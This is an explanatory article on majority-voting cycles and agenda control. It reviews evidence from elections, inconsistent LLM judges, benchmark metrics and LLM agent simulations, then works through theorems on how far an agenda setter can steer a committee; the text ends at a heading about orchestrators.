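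These findings mean that a committee can have a cycle and still make decisions that look orderly. They do not mean that cycles are rare in small committees, because the experimenters built the cycles in. An observer who saw only the final choices could easily conclude, wrongly, that the group had a stable majority preference. An observer could also infer a cycle where there was none, since groups in Sauermann's experiment drifted away from a stable option when they had one.

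### Why theory predicts more cycles than researchers find

Much of the gap comes from the assumption of random rankings, since real voters' rankings have a good deal in common. Barbaro and Kurella found that people rated parties lower the further the parties were from their own left-right position. Centrist parties were much less likely than their neighbours to be ranked last. In the Dutch contest, fewer than 20% of respondents put D66 last, and about 80% had single-peaked preferences over the three parties.

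Cycles can be rare even when preferences are not strictly single-peaked. In a large survey, almost every possible ranking has some supporters, so the conditions that rule out cycles with certainty nearly always fail. But a tendency toward single-peaked preferences can be enough to prevent cycles. Voters don't have to think in only one dimension, either. Barbaro and Kurella needed two factors to explain people's ratings in 34% of elections and three in 49%. Cycles are possible with two or three dimensions, but they almost never occurred in these elections.

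Differences in general popularity have a similar effect. Song compared 41,512 pairs of politicians whose median ratings differed, and the politician with the lower median won a majority over the other in only 213. Medians can always be ranked from highest to lowest, so cycles are unlikely if medians predict nearly every pairwise result. Cycles are most likely among politicians with almost equal ratings, where small differences in support can decide each comparison.

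A second explanation is that voters choose from a limited set of options. An election offers a short list of parties, and a legislature usually considers a few versions of a bill, so the option that would complete a cycle may be missing. Rules can also keep unrelated issues apart. Swiss law requires each referendum question to address a single issue, and Bochsler points out that this prevents votes on mixed packages, which would be more likely to produce cycles.

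Missing records hide cycles without preventing them. The surveys suggest that full rankings would reveal few hidden cycles in national elections. The number of hidden cycles in legislatures is unknown, because the procedures that limit the number of votes also limit what historians can learn.

### From electorates to small groups

A country's voters can have a stable majority preference even when some small committees drawn from them do not. Barbaro and Kurella's *Electronic supplementary material* (2025) lists how many respondents held each ranking of the three Dutch parties. The combined votes of the 406 respondents who ranked all three without ties contain no cycle. But a committee of three picked at random from these respondents would have a cycle about 4% of the time, not far below the 5.6% for random rankings.

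In the full group, the more common rankings outweigh those that would create a cycle, but a randomly drawn committee of three may leave out the people who hold the more common rankings. The Dutch contest was unusually close, so committees drawn from most other electorates would probably cycle less often.

Cycles were also less common in larger online polls. Andrew Myers, who runs a voting service that asks people to rank options, examined 10,354 nonpolitical polls. Cycles occurred in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. The polls were not a random sample of group decisions, and larger polls may have been about different kinds of questions. But theory also predicts fewer cycles when there are more voters, and 17% is far above the rate in national elections, where one in 253 had a cycle.

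A small team of AI agents may also face many more options than a voter does. Barbaro and Kurella's surveys covered at most nine parties or candidates, while a team reviewing code could compare twenty patches. The surveys cannot show how often cycles would appear among twenty options, even for human voters.

The strongest reason for caution in applying the election evidence to AI agents is that voters' agreement comes from parties competing along familiar political lines, where voters learn to place them. Nothing similar guarantees that separate reviewers for cost, speed and safety will see their options in a common order. The election evidence is more relevant to a large panel of evaluators that apply roughly the same standard to options of clearly different quality, which is closer to the film ratings.

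## Do AI agents and evaluators cycle?

Reports of cyclic preferences in AI systems can describe two different things. A single language model may contradict itself by choosing answer A over B, B over C, and C over A. Or several evaluators may each be consistent while their majority votes form a cycle, like those of the reviewers for cost, speed and safety. More careful measurement can often remove a single model's contradictions, but it can't remove a cycle among consistent evaluators, because none of them has made a mistake.

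### Judges that contradict themselves

Developers often use a language model as a judge, which reads an instruction and two answers and picks the better answer. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two older OpenAI models as judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used AlpacaEval, a collection of about 800 instructions with stored answers from many models. They chose four sets of three models, some closely matched and others far apart in quality. For each instruction, the judge compared every pair of answers within a set in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged its preferences.

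| Judge | Inconsistent triples, counting near-ties | Strict cycles only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | 0.25–2.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | 0.25–2.0% |

The higher rates, reported in the study's main text, come from counting any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. A triple then counts as inconsistent if, for example, A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C. Without this rule, few inconsistent triples remain, and nearly all are true cycles. By comparison, a judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

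GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate of strict cycles doesn't show that it judges well, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would never cycle. For over 96% of instructions, at least one of its verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. Averaging over both orders left most of its preferences close to 50%. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, then decided the comparison.

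This sensitivity to order, known as position bias, also accounts for most of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles. When it compared answers from three closely matched models, it produced 23 strict cycles, and in 22 of them at least one verdict depended on the order of the answers. The remaining cycle was the only one among the 217 instructions where no verdict depended on order. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, but only one instruction in this test supports that conclusion. The comparison is also confounded, because verdicts are probably most likely to stay the same in both orders when one answer is clearly better, and such answers are unlikely to form a cycle anyway.

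Changing the prompt helped little. Giving the judge a checklist of questions about each answer left the number of strict cycles at 23. Asking it to reason before deciding made its verdicts less sensitive to order but raised the number of cycles to 47. Allowing it to declare a tie made inconsistency even more common.

Rankings changed more than the rarity of cycles would suggest. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline model. When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking. But after they averaged the verdicts over all instructions, there was no strict cycle among the 20 models. Rankings can shift without a cycle because the gap between two models can depend on the baseline. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were even against each other, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of comparisons with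 Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won only 68%. Whoever picks the baseline therefore has some influence over the ranking even when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

Comparing each pair of answers only once, in random order, did produce a cycle among whole models. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

### When judges become inconsistent

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, propose two conditions under which a judge will contradict itself. The first is that the answers differ by less than the judge can detect. The second is that each answer is best in a different respect, such as when one is the most rigorous, another the richest in content and a third the most vivid. A judge that prefers whichever answer is better on most qualities can then cycle, and Kenneth May suggested in 1954 that people do the same. Yu and colleagues argue for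 both conditions but did not test them separately. The first fits the finding that GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent on closely matched models.

Yu and colleagues report 67.96% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba. This does not necessarily contradict the low rates for GPT-4-Turbo, because the figure is not a share of triples. They compared seven answers to each question, treated a pair as tied if the verdict changed with the order in which the two answers were shown, and counted every answer that belonged to some loop of wins and ties. A single unstable verdict can make all seven answers count as non-transitive. This happens if a judge ranks them perfectly from first to seventh, except that its verdict on the first and the seventh changes with the order shown.

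The measure is more useful for comparing judges on the same data. Yu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, with and without the roughly 20% of verdicts that conflicted with an overall order. Removing those verdicts cut the measure from 64.3% to 50.5%, whereas removing a random 20% made little difference. The greater consistency did little to improve accuracy, as the smaller model's agreement with human raters rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

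### Newer models, and one model with several rankings

Newer judges are not always more consistent. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found violation rates of 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 4.7% for GPT-4o, the oldest of the three. These rates exclude some triples that could not have formed a cycle, so they aren't comparable with those for GPT-4-Turbo. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that inconsistency is common, varies by model and task, and is worse in weaker judges.

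The most detailed recent test is Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, which covers seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. In each of four tasks, every model compared all pairs of 50 items many times, with four wordings and with the items in both orders. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life.

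The researchers tested whether random noise around a single ranking could explain the contradictions. Suppose a model chooses A over B in 70% of runs and B over C in 60%. If each item has one underlying score, blurred by independent noise, the model should choose A over C in at least 70% of runs. The models broke this rule by more than chance allowed in nearly every combination of model and task, even when the wording and order were fixed. A model can break the rule without cycling, for example by choosing A over C in 65% of runs, but some violations were cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

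Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it held several consistent rankings and drew one of them for each answer. If so, a judge that contradicts itself can resemble a committee that cycles. For example, a model might answer as the cost reviewer would one-third of the time, as the speed reviewer would one-third of the time, and as the safety reviewer would one-third of the time. Over many runs, it would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Asking more copies of a model can remove a chance cycle if all the copies draw on one set of weights for the options, as in the Luce model, but in this example it would make the cycle more certain.

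The explanation doesn't fit every case. Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it had about three rankings of the jokes but only one for each of the other tasks. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted model needed only one ranking, even though noise around a single ranking had almost always failed to explain the contradictions. Something else must cause the contradictions in most of those eight. Perhaps the AI model weighs different qualities when it compares different pairs. The largest model tested had 35 billion parameters, so the strongest models of 2026 may behave differently.

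### Consistent measures whose majority cycles

Automatic measures give clearer evidence of cycles among consistent evaluators, because a measure such as response time always puts the options in a single order. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats such measures as voters and language models as the options. Its main data come from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, for which the HELM framework records accuracy, speed and other measures. Three models produced this result on formal logic.

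| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Output length | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. This is the same pattern as for releases A, B and C, but with real data.

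Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They treated every set of three measures, out of six, as a committee, which gives 20 committees. For each committee they checked every set of three models, ignoring comparisons in which the scores were almost equal. The 22 models form 1,540 such sets, so the search covered about 30,800 combinations per subject, and a subject counted if any one of them produced a cycle. If the measures had ranked the models at random, a search this wide would have found a cycle in practically every subject. The count therefore shows that someone free to choose both the measures and the models can nearly always build a cycle. It doesn't show how likely a cycle is for a particular committee and list of options.

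A separate test by Gordienko and colleagues comes closer to measuring that chance. They fixed 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 sets of measures in advance, and checked them on all 57 subjects. The majority ranking had no inconsistency in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same sizes. The 93.65% is inflated, however, because four of the six measures were slightly different versions of accuracy, and two near-identical measures in a set of three almost always form a majority by themselves. Sets with two accuracy measures and one efficiency measure had no cycles in 99.94% of cases, compared with only 80.84% for sets with one accuracy measure, response time and output length.

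Gordienko and colleagues also examined PMLB and OpenML, two collections of results for simpler machine-learning methods, and counted how often one option beat all the others.

| Data | Voters | No cycle | One option beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Accuracy, response time, output length | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | Accuracy, two measures of robustness | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | Accuracy, training time, prediction time | 50% | 76% |

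The last column matters more for agenda control. If the measures vote on one pair of options at a time, a setter who controls only the order of the votes can change the result in 16% of the MMLU cases, 5% of the PMLB cases and 24% of the OpenML cases. Many of the other cases with a cycle have a clear winner that beats every option in the cycle.

Cycles seem to be frequent only when the options are similar and the criteria conflict. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) reports no cycles among four models on a dataset of 253 items, where one model clearly beat the other three.

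Even when the measures are fixed, small differences in the test questions can create or remove a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues took the MMLU cases that had no cycle under accuracy, time and length, and recalculated the measures on random resamples of the test questions. On average, about 6% of the resamples produced a cycle.

### Does a change of leader show a cycle?

Groups that decide repeatedly may reveal a cycle by reversing their own decisions. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy in which every worker is a language model (Llama 3.1 8B) with a short biography and a skill level. The workers choose how many hours to work, and a planner sets their income tax rates. In one version, the workers read the candidates' platforms and elect the next planner at the end of each tax year. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Total welfare jumped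 when a good tax schedule came in and drifted when a poor one did.

This turnover is consistent with a majority cycle but doesn't establish one. A cycle requires the same voters, preferences and candidates throughout, and in the simulation the candidates could change from year to year. If each new planner were better liked than the last, the same turnover would occur without a cycle. The workers' preferences could also change, since each new tax schedule altered their incomes. And the model chose its words partly at random, so two close elections between the same candidates could end differently. Karten and colleagues report no rankings of the candidates and no votes between past planners. To test for a cycle, they could have stopped the simulation in one year and asked all 100 workers to rank the same platforms.

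Stable leadership is equally weak evidence that no cycle exists. In a run with three workers, two of them repeatedly voted each other into office, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. If taxes mainly divide income among the three, the excluded worker could offer one of the pair a better deal and form a new majority, just as any split of 100 units of compute can lose to another. The pair may have stayed together because nobody made such an offer.

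### Agents that follow the majority

Conformity is a reason to expect fewer cycles among agents that talk to each other than among agents that rank options alone. The cycle over the releases ends if one reviewer adopts another's ranking, but the winner depends on whose ranking that reviewer adopts. If the cost reviewer adopts the speed reviewer's ranking, two of the three reviewers hold the same ranking and B wins every comparison. If the speed reviewer adopts the safety reviewer's ranking instead, C wins.

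Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, measured how readily agents give way. They placed 36 copies of a language model in a network and gave them up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Each agent could see only its neighbours' choices. Half the agents earned £0.20 for agreement on red and £0.15 for agreement on blue, and these amounts were reversed for the other half. Without full agreement, no agent earned anything.

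OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games, while the six open models did so in only 165 of 2,160, mostly when every agent could message the whole network. ChatGPT 5.6-sol was more likely to follow the majority of its neighbours and less likely to hold out for its own colour. But even ChatGPT 5.6-sol never reached agreement in a network of tight clusters when agents could not send messages. Agents that work in separate sub-teams may therefore keep disagreeing even if each one is willing to follow its neighbours.

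Jones and colleagues found a tendency that could remove cycles, but their experiment couldn't show it removing any, because no cycle is possible with two colours. The payments also rewarded agreement on either colour over disagreement, whereas a safety reviewer instructed to block risky releases has no such reason to give way.

Conformity can even strengthen a cycle if the group votes on one pair at a time. Suppose a fourth agent joins the three reviewers and votes with the majority on every pair. It will vote for A over B, B over C, and C over A. This enlarges the majority at every step of the cycle, and the new agent's votes are inconsistent. To remove a cycle, agents have to converge on a whole ranking or a single favourite, which is easier when they discuss all the options together.

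### What nobody seems to have counted

We found no study that collects full rankings from a committee of language-model agents and counts how often the majority preference cycles. The closest is *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026), which used 3,600 sets of verdicts from language-model judges, with each set covering seven AI systems and five questions. Across six groups of systems, the share of sets containing a majority cycle ranged from 29.5% to 40.25%. These rates aren't high for seven options, since three voters ranking just five options at random produce a cycle about 32% of the time.

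More importantly, each set probably contains the verdicts of only one judge. The data cover 63 systems, or nine groups of seven, which makes 400 sets per group, the number that ten judges and 40 batches of questions would give. If each set does come from one judge, these cycles result from combining that judge's verdicts on different questions, and they don't show how often several judges voting on the same question would cycle.

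The benchmark results suggest that votes among agents with the same model and similar instructions may rarely cycle, since the near-identical accuracy measures almost never did. Agents with separate goals may be closer to the committees of accuracy, time and length, which had a cycle in about one case in five. To check, an experimenter could give such agents a fixed list of options and collect their full rankings before and after discussion. The rankings from before would show whether the agents' roles produce cycles, and those from after would show whether conformity removes them.

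## How far can an agenda setter steer the group?

With the three releases, the setter could choose the outcome whether the reviewers voted sincerely or looked ahead. With four options, looking ahead can protect the voters, but only if the setter has to fix the agenda in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. The setter has no vote and likes option w best, then x, y and z. Three voters rank the options as follows.

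| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | w | x | y |
| 2 | x | y | z | w |
| 3 | y | z | w | x |

The initial default is z. In each round, the setter proposes an option, and the voters decide by majority between it and the current default. The winner becomes the new default, and the default after the last round is final.

Comparing the rankings pair by pair gives the majority's preferences.

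| Pair | Majority choice | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|
| y and z | y | 2 and 3 |
| x and y | x | 1 and 2 |
| w and x | w | 1 and 3 |
| z and w | z | 1, 2 and 3 |
| z and x | z | 1 and 3 |
| y and w | y | 2 and 3 |

The first four rows form a cycle: y beats z, x beats y, w beats x, and z beats w.

### Sincere voters

If the voters are sincere, the setter can follow the cycle to its favourite, w, in three votes. It proposes y, which beats z, then x, which beats y, and finally w, which beats x.

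Every voter prefers z, where the group started, to w, where it ended. A different pair of voters formed the majority in each vote, and the group never voted on w against z.

In a space of two or more dimensions, a chain of majority votes can connect almost any two points. McKelvey (1979) concluded in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that a setter can therefore design an agenda that ends at virtually any point, including points that every voter likes less than some alternative.

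McKelvey's theorem requires only weak assumptions about voters' preferences. Preferences must be continuous, so that a tiny change in an option makes only a tiny difference to a voter, and no two voters may have identical preferences in any small region. There must also be no unbeaten point, which is usually true in several dimensions. The conclusion that a setter can control the group requires two further assumptions, which Miller spells out: the setter knows every voter's preferences, and the voters always vote sincerely.

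Miller's account of the proof uses the yolk, a circle whose size measures how far the voters' favourites are from perfect balance. For any current option, some other point beats it and lies further from the yolk's centre, so the setter can move the group outward one vote at a time until it is very far out. A point beats any rival that lies more than one yolk diameter further from the centre. Once the current option is that much further out than the setter's target, the target wins the final vote.

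This route may be long. Each vote can take the group at most one diameter farther from the centre, so reaching a point ten radii away takes at least five votes, and the proposals have to jump back and forth across the space. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller concluded that a setter can move a group towards the centre much more easily than away from it. A setter with time for only two or three proposals may therefore have to settle for something fairly central.

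### Sophisticated voters and a fixed agenda

If the voters look ahead and the setter must announce all its proposals before the first vote, the agenda y, x, w no longer works. In the last round, w would beat x but lose to y or z. So in the second round, with y as the default, accepting x would lead to w, while rejecting it would keep y. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to w, so they reject x. In the first round, accepting y leads to y and rejecting it leads to z, so voters 2 and 3 accept. The outcome is y, the setter's third choice.

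The setter does better by proposing x first and y second. If x passes, it beats y in the second round. If x fails, z loses to y in the second round. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between x and y, so voters 1 and 2 choose x, even though a majority prefers z to x.

The setter cannot get w with any fixed agenda. Once adopted, w would have to survive every later proposal, and it beats only x, so the later proposals could lead only to x or w. But z beats both, so if the voters rejected w and kept z, they could keep it to the end. The vote on w would then be a choice between w and z, and all three voters prefer z.

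The general rule uses a relation called covering. Option A covers option B if A beats B and every option that beats A also beats B. Here z covers w, because z beats w and y, the only option that beats z, also beats w. But z does not cover x, because y beats z but loses to x.

With sophisticated voters and a fixed agenda of this kind, the setter can get its favourite among the options that the default does not cover. The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast published this result in 1984. In an earlier conference version, *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), they had already drawn the main conclusion that the way a group builds its agenda limits what a majority can choose.

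An option is within reach if it beats the default, or beats another option that beats the default. In either case, the default does not cover it. Sophisticated voters limit the setter to two such steps, however long the fixed agenda is. The setter can therefore reach x, by moving from z to y to x, but not w, which is three steps away.

The uncovered set consists of the options that no other option covers, which in this example are x, y and z. In a two-dimensional space where voters prefer nearer points, Miller reports that this set lies within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre. When the yolk is small, voters who look ahead can therefore confine the setter to a small area. In *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice*, McKelvey later argued that the uncovered set also contains the outcomes of two-candidate elections and of cooperation in small committees.

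Being uncovered doesn't guarantee that an option can win. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, studied a setter who must put every option on the agenda and can choose only the order. He proved that an option can win under some order if and only if it belongs to a set that meets three conditions: the option beats every other member, the majority's preferences among the members contain no cycle, and no option outside the set beats every member. In one of his examples with nine options, six are uncovered but only five can win. In the four-option example, every uncovered option can win: x, y and z each win under some order, and w cannot.

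Banks's requirement that every option come to a vote protects the voters. Suppose the default were y instead of z, and the setter could leave options out. It could propose w and then x. If w passed, it would also beat x and become the final outcome. If w failed, x would beat y and become the outcome instead. The first vote would therefore be a choice between w and x, and since w beats x, the voters would accept w. They would never get to vote on z, which they all prefer to w.

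The limit also depends on each winner having to face the later proposals. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that real legislatures often use other kinds of agenda, and that allowing them increases the setter's influence, even if everyone votes strategically. For example, suppose the first proposal to pass becomes final, the default is z again, and the setter announces the order w, x, y. If only y were left, it would beat z, so voters deciding on x would compare it with y and accept x. Voters deciding on w therefore compare it with x, and voters 1 and 3 accept w. The setter gets its favourite from a fixed agenda because w is never put to a vote against y.

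### A setter who adapts

Most setters don't have to announce all their proposals in advance. A committee chair can see how one vote went before choosing the next proposal. This freedom lets the setter adapt, but it might also weaken the setter, who can't commit to a later proposal that it won't want to make when the time comes. Ali and colleagues asked which effect is stronger, and in their example the setter again gets w, even though the voters look ahead.

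In the last round, the setter proposes the option it likes best among those that beat the default. If the default is z, only y beats it, so the outcome is y. If the default is y, the outcome is x. If the default is x, both w and z beat it, and the setter chooses w. If the default is w, the setter keeps it.

With two rounds left and z as the default, the voters know that keeping z will lead to y. If they accept y now, the setter will propose x in the last round and it will pass. A vote on y is therefore a choice between x and y as the final outcome, and x wins. The rest of this table follows from the same reasoning.

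| Current default | Outcome with one round left | With two rounds left | With three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

With three rounds left, the setter proposes y. Accepting it leads to w, and rejecting it leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so y passes. For the same reason, they vote for x in the second round and w in the third.

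The proposals are the same three that worked on sincere voters, who formed a new majority each time. Sophisticated voters form the same majority in every round, and voter 2 is outvoted all three times.

Voters 1 and 3 both prefer z to w, but they can't keep z, because if it were still the default in the last round, the setter would propose y and voters 2 and 3 would accept. All three voters would gain from an agreement to reject every proposal, but voters 2 and 3 would also gain from breaking it in the last round. Ali and colleagues leave open how much voters could protect themselves by forming blocs that vote together.

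The setter can also skip the intermediate steps and propose w in the first round. Voters 1 and 3 will accept, because rejecting it leads to x. Two of the three voters would then have replaced z with an option that all three like less. Someone who assumed the votes reflected sincere preferences would wrongly conclude that the majority preferred w to z.

Under a fixed agenda, voters who reject w can keep z, because the later proposals that would let w survive can't defeat z. But an adaptive setter can respond to the rejection with a proposal that does defeat z.

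### When an adaptive setter always wins

Ali and colleagues identify the condition that gives the setter this power. They call a choice problem manipulable if every option except the setter's favourite has an alternative that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. In the example, the setter and a majority both prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x, so the setter can get a majority to replace any default except w.

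Their main theorem covers a finite list of options where no one is indifferent between any two. When the number of rounds is at least the number of options minus one, the setter gets its favourite from every possible default if and only if the problem is manipulable. This holds in every equilibrium where everyone acts in their own best interest at each stage, given what the others will do, and voters vote as if their own vote were decisive. The proof extends the table above by showing that each additional round lets the setter improve the outcome once more, until it gets its favourite.

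Although the voters have to look ahead, the setter can simply treat every round as if it were the last and propose its favourite among the options that beat the current default.

A cycle alone doesn't make a problem manipulable, because the setter's own ranking matters too. Among the three releases, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A setter that ranks them ABC can move the group from C to B and from B to A, so with two rounds it gets A from any default. A setter that ranks them ACB has the same favourite but can't move the group from C, because the only release it likes better is A, which loses to C. With these three releases, the setter has full power only if its ranking matches that of one of the reviewers.

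If the majority's preferences contain no cycle, there is a Condorcet winner, and the problem is manipulable only if that option is the setter's favourite. In the dispute over testing times, for instance, 12 hours beat both 4 and 48. A setter that wants 48 hours can't move the group away from 12. But if the default is 4 hours, the setter can leave out 12 and propose 48, which beats 4. A Condorcet winner therefore protects the group only if it is the default or someone else can propose it.

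Having a Condorcet winner can also expose the group to pressure from outside. Anesi and Yu (2025), in *No Way Out*, study committees that choose repeatedly and learn about each option by trying it. Suppose a committee would have tried B first, but an interest group forces it to try A instead. The members may change their minds about A, but they learn nothing new about the other options. If B was the Condorcet winner, it still beats every untried option, so the committee must choose A or B next. If it chooses A, the interest group has gained. If it chooses B, it has tried both options once, so its later choices are the same as if it had tried B and then A. So when there is always a Condorcet winner, forcing an option through once can never make the committee choose that option less often overall. Without one, the members might turn to C and never return to A.

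An adaptive setter may also do worse than one with a fixed agenda if the problem isn't manipulable. In a second example from Ali and colleagues, the default is again z, and a majority prefers x to both w and z, and w to y. If z survives to the last round, the setter will propose x, which will pass. The voters know this, so they refuse anything that would lead to w. If the setter could commit to proposing w first and y second, rejecting w would lead to y, so the majority that prefers w to y would accept w. An adaptive setter can't make this work because the voters know that, after they reject w, it would propose x instead of y.

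### Shared resources and many issues

Manipulability always holds when no voter has a veto and the group is dividing a resource that everyone, including the setter, wants. If any voter has more than the minimum, the setter can propose to take some of that voter's share and divide it among everyone else, including itself.

In the earlier example, three agents share 100 units of compute. Suppose there is also a setter who starts with nothing and offers each supporter one extra unit.

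| Split | Setter | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Who gains a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| First proposal | 32 | 0 | 34 | 34 | Agents 2 and 3 |
| Second proposal | 64 | 1 | 35 | 0 | Agents 1 and 2 |
| Third proposal | 97 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Agents 1 and 3 |

Sincere agents approve each of these proposals because two of them gain a unit each time. Sophisticated agents approve them too. If they rejected the first proposal, the setter could still make two more, and the group would end with the split in the second-proposal row. Agents 1 and 3 each get one more unit under the final split than under that one, so they vote for all three proposals. Agent 1 helps cut its own share from 34 units to 2 because it would otherwise end with 1.

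If the resource can be divided as finely as the setter likes, the setter gets all of it. Ali and colleagues prove that three rounds are enough for this under any rule that requires at most two-thirds of the votes. The result depends on voters breaking ties consistently, meaning that a voter who is indifferent between two final outcomes always chooses the same one.

Stricter voting rules mainly slow the agenda setter down. If a change needs q of n votes, the setter needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, which is also the rule's Nakamura number. Under a four-of-five rule, for example, five rounds are enough. The result covers every rule except those that give somebody a veto, such as unanimity.

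A setter can gain power over other decisions by combining them with a division of money or resources. Adding transferable money or resources to any choice problem makes it manipulable under every rule without a veto. For example, a setter that couldn't get its preferred release in a separate vote could offer packages that combine a release with a division of compute. In the model, such transfers only need to be possible, and the setter ends up giving nothing away.

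The condition also holds for almost every arrangement of favourite points in a space of three or more dimensions, provided that everyone prefers points nearer their own favourite. If the current option is not the setter's favourite, there is a plane through it at right angles to the direction the setter wants to go. A very small move within this plane leaves the setter almost no worse off. Because the voters' favourites almost never balance perfectly, a majority will support some such move. The setter can tilt this move slightly towards its own favourite. If the tilt is small enough, the same majority still gains, and now the setter does too.

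In two dimensions, a line takes the place of the plane, and voters along a line can have a stable median. The condition then fails whenever the setter's favourite lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' favourites. In one dimension, the setter can't improve on any option between its own favourite and the median voter's.

An agenda setter can gain by combining issues. If reviewers are deciding on testing time and the share of users who receive a release on the first day, adding a third issue can give the setter control of all three. This works even if the default on the third issue is already what the setter wants.

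With three dimensions and enough rounds, an adaptive setter can pull the group to a distant point even if the voters' favourite points lie close together and the default lies among them. But if the agenda is fixed, sophisticated voters who nearly agree can keep the outcome close to the default.

The theorem is less sweeping for a short list of separate options, because only some sets of rankings make such a list manipulable, as the three releases show. A longer list can also require more rounds. With twenty patches for a bug, the theorem guarantees the setter its favourite only if there are at least 19 rounds, although fewer may be enough in practice.

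### How much depends on the assumptions

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) explicitly assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. A setter that lacks this knowledge may propose something that fails, or offer voters more than it needs to.

*Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov, 2024) studies this problem for proposals along a single line, where the setter wants the largest change it can get and may try again after a rejection. Suppose one voter's ideal change is 1 in ordinary circumstances and 3 in exceptional ones. If the alternative were no change, this voter would accept anything up to 2 in ordinary circumstances and up to 6 in exceptional ones. A setter that knew the circumstances could therefore get 2 or 6.

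If only the voter knows the circumstances, the setter can begin with a proposal near 4. In exceptional circumstances, the voter likes 4 as much as 2, since both are one unit from its ideal of 3, so it gains nothing by waiting for a lower offer and accepts. In ordinary circumstances it refuses, and the setter falls back to 2. Not knowing the circumstances leaves the setter about 2 units worse off in the exceptional case and no worse off in the ordinary one.

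With several voters, the setter may lose even less. Evdokimov shows that if at least two votes are needed and the voters are equally well informed, the setter can do as well as if it knew everything. This is the setter's best possible result when the voters have almost perfect information and nobody minds waiting, but other results are possible. The model also has no cycles, so it doesn't show how an uninformed setter would do in the four-option example. *Agenda control under policy uncertainty* reports that a separate problem, uncertainty about what the options will do, substantially changes the standard predictions. It also reports that agenda control discourages legislators from trying new policies over time.

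The assumption of a single setter matters more. Suppose somebody who shares voter 3's ranking makes the last proposal in the four-option example. If the default is then z or w, they propose y, which passes. If the default is y, they keep it, and if it is x, they replace it with z. The original setter can now do no better than y, whatever it proposes in the first two rounds, so changing one proposer has moved the outcome from the original setter's favourite to the last proposer's. Ali and colleagues cite an earlier model with changing proposers in which the last proposer is also effectively a dictator. They leave open what happens when a committee controls the agenda.

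The voters and the setter must also know which round is last. If the group could reconsider its choice indefinitely, the setter in this example would get only y.

Finally, the results cover groups whose voters are all sincere or all sophisticated, and a mixed group can behave differently from both. Suppose voter 1 is sincere, and the other two look ahead and know that voter 1 is sincere. Voter 1 likes z best, so it votes against every proposal to replace z. If z survives to the last round, y will replace it. Voter 3 likes y best, so it will also reject any earlier proposal that would lead to something else. Voters 1 and 3 are a majority, so the outcome is y. The setter would have got w if all three voters had looked ahead or all three had been sincere. Ali and colleagues suspect that the effect of partial foresight depends on its form and on whether it differs between voters, and this case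 supports them.

### What an orchestrator might be able to do

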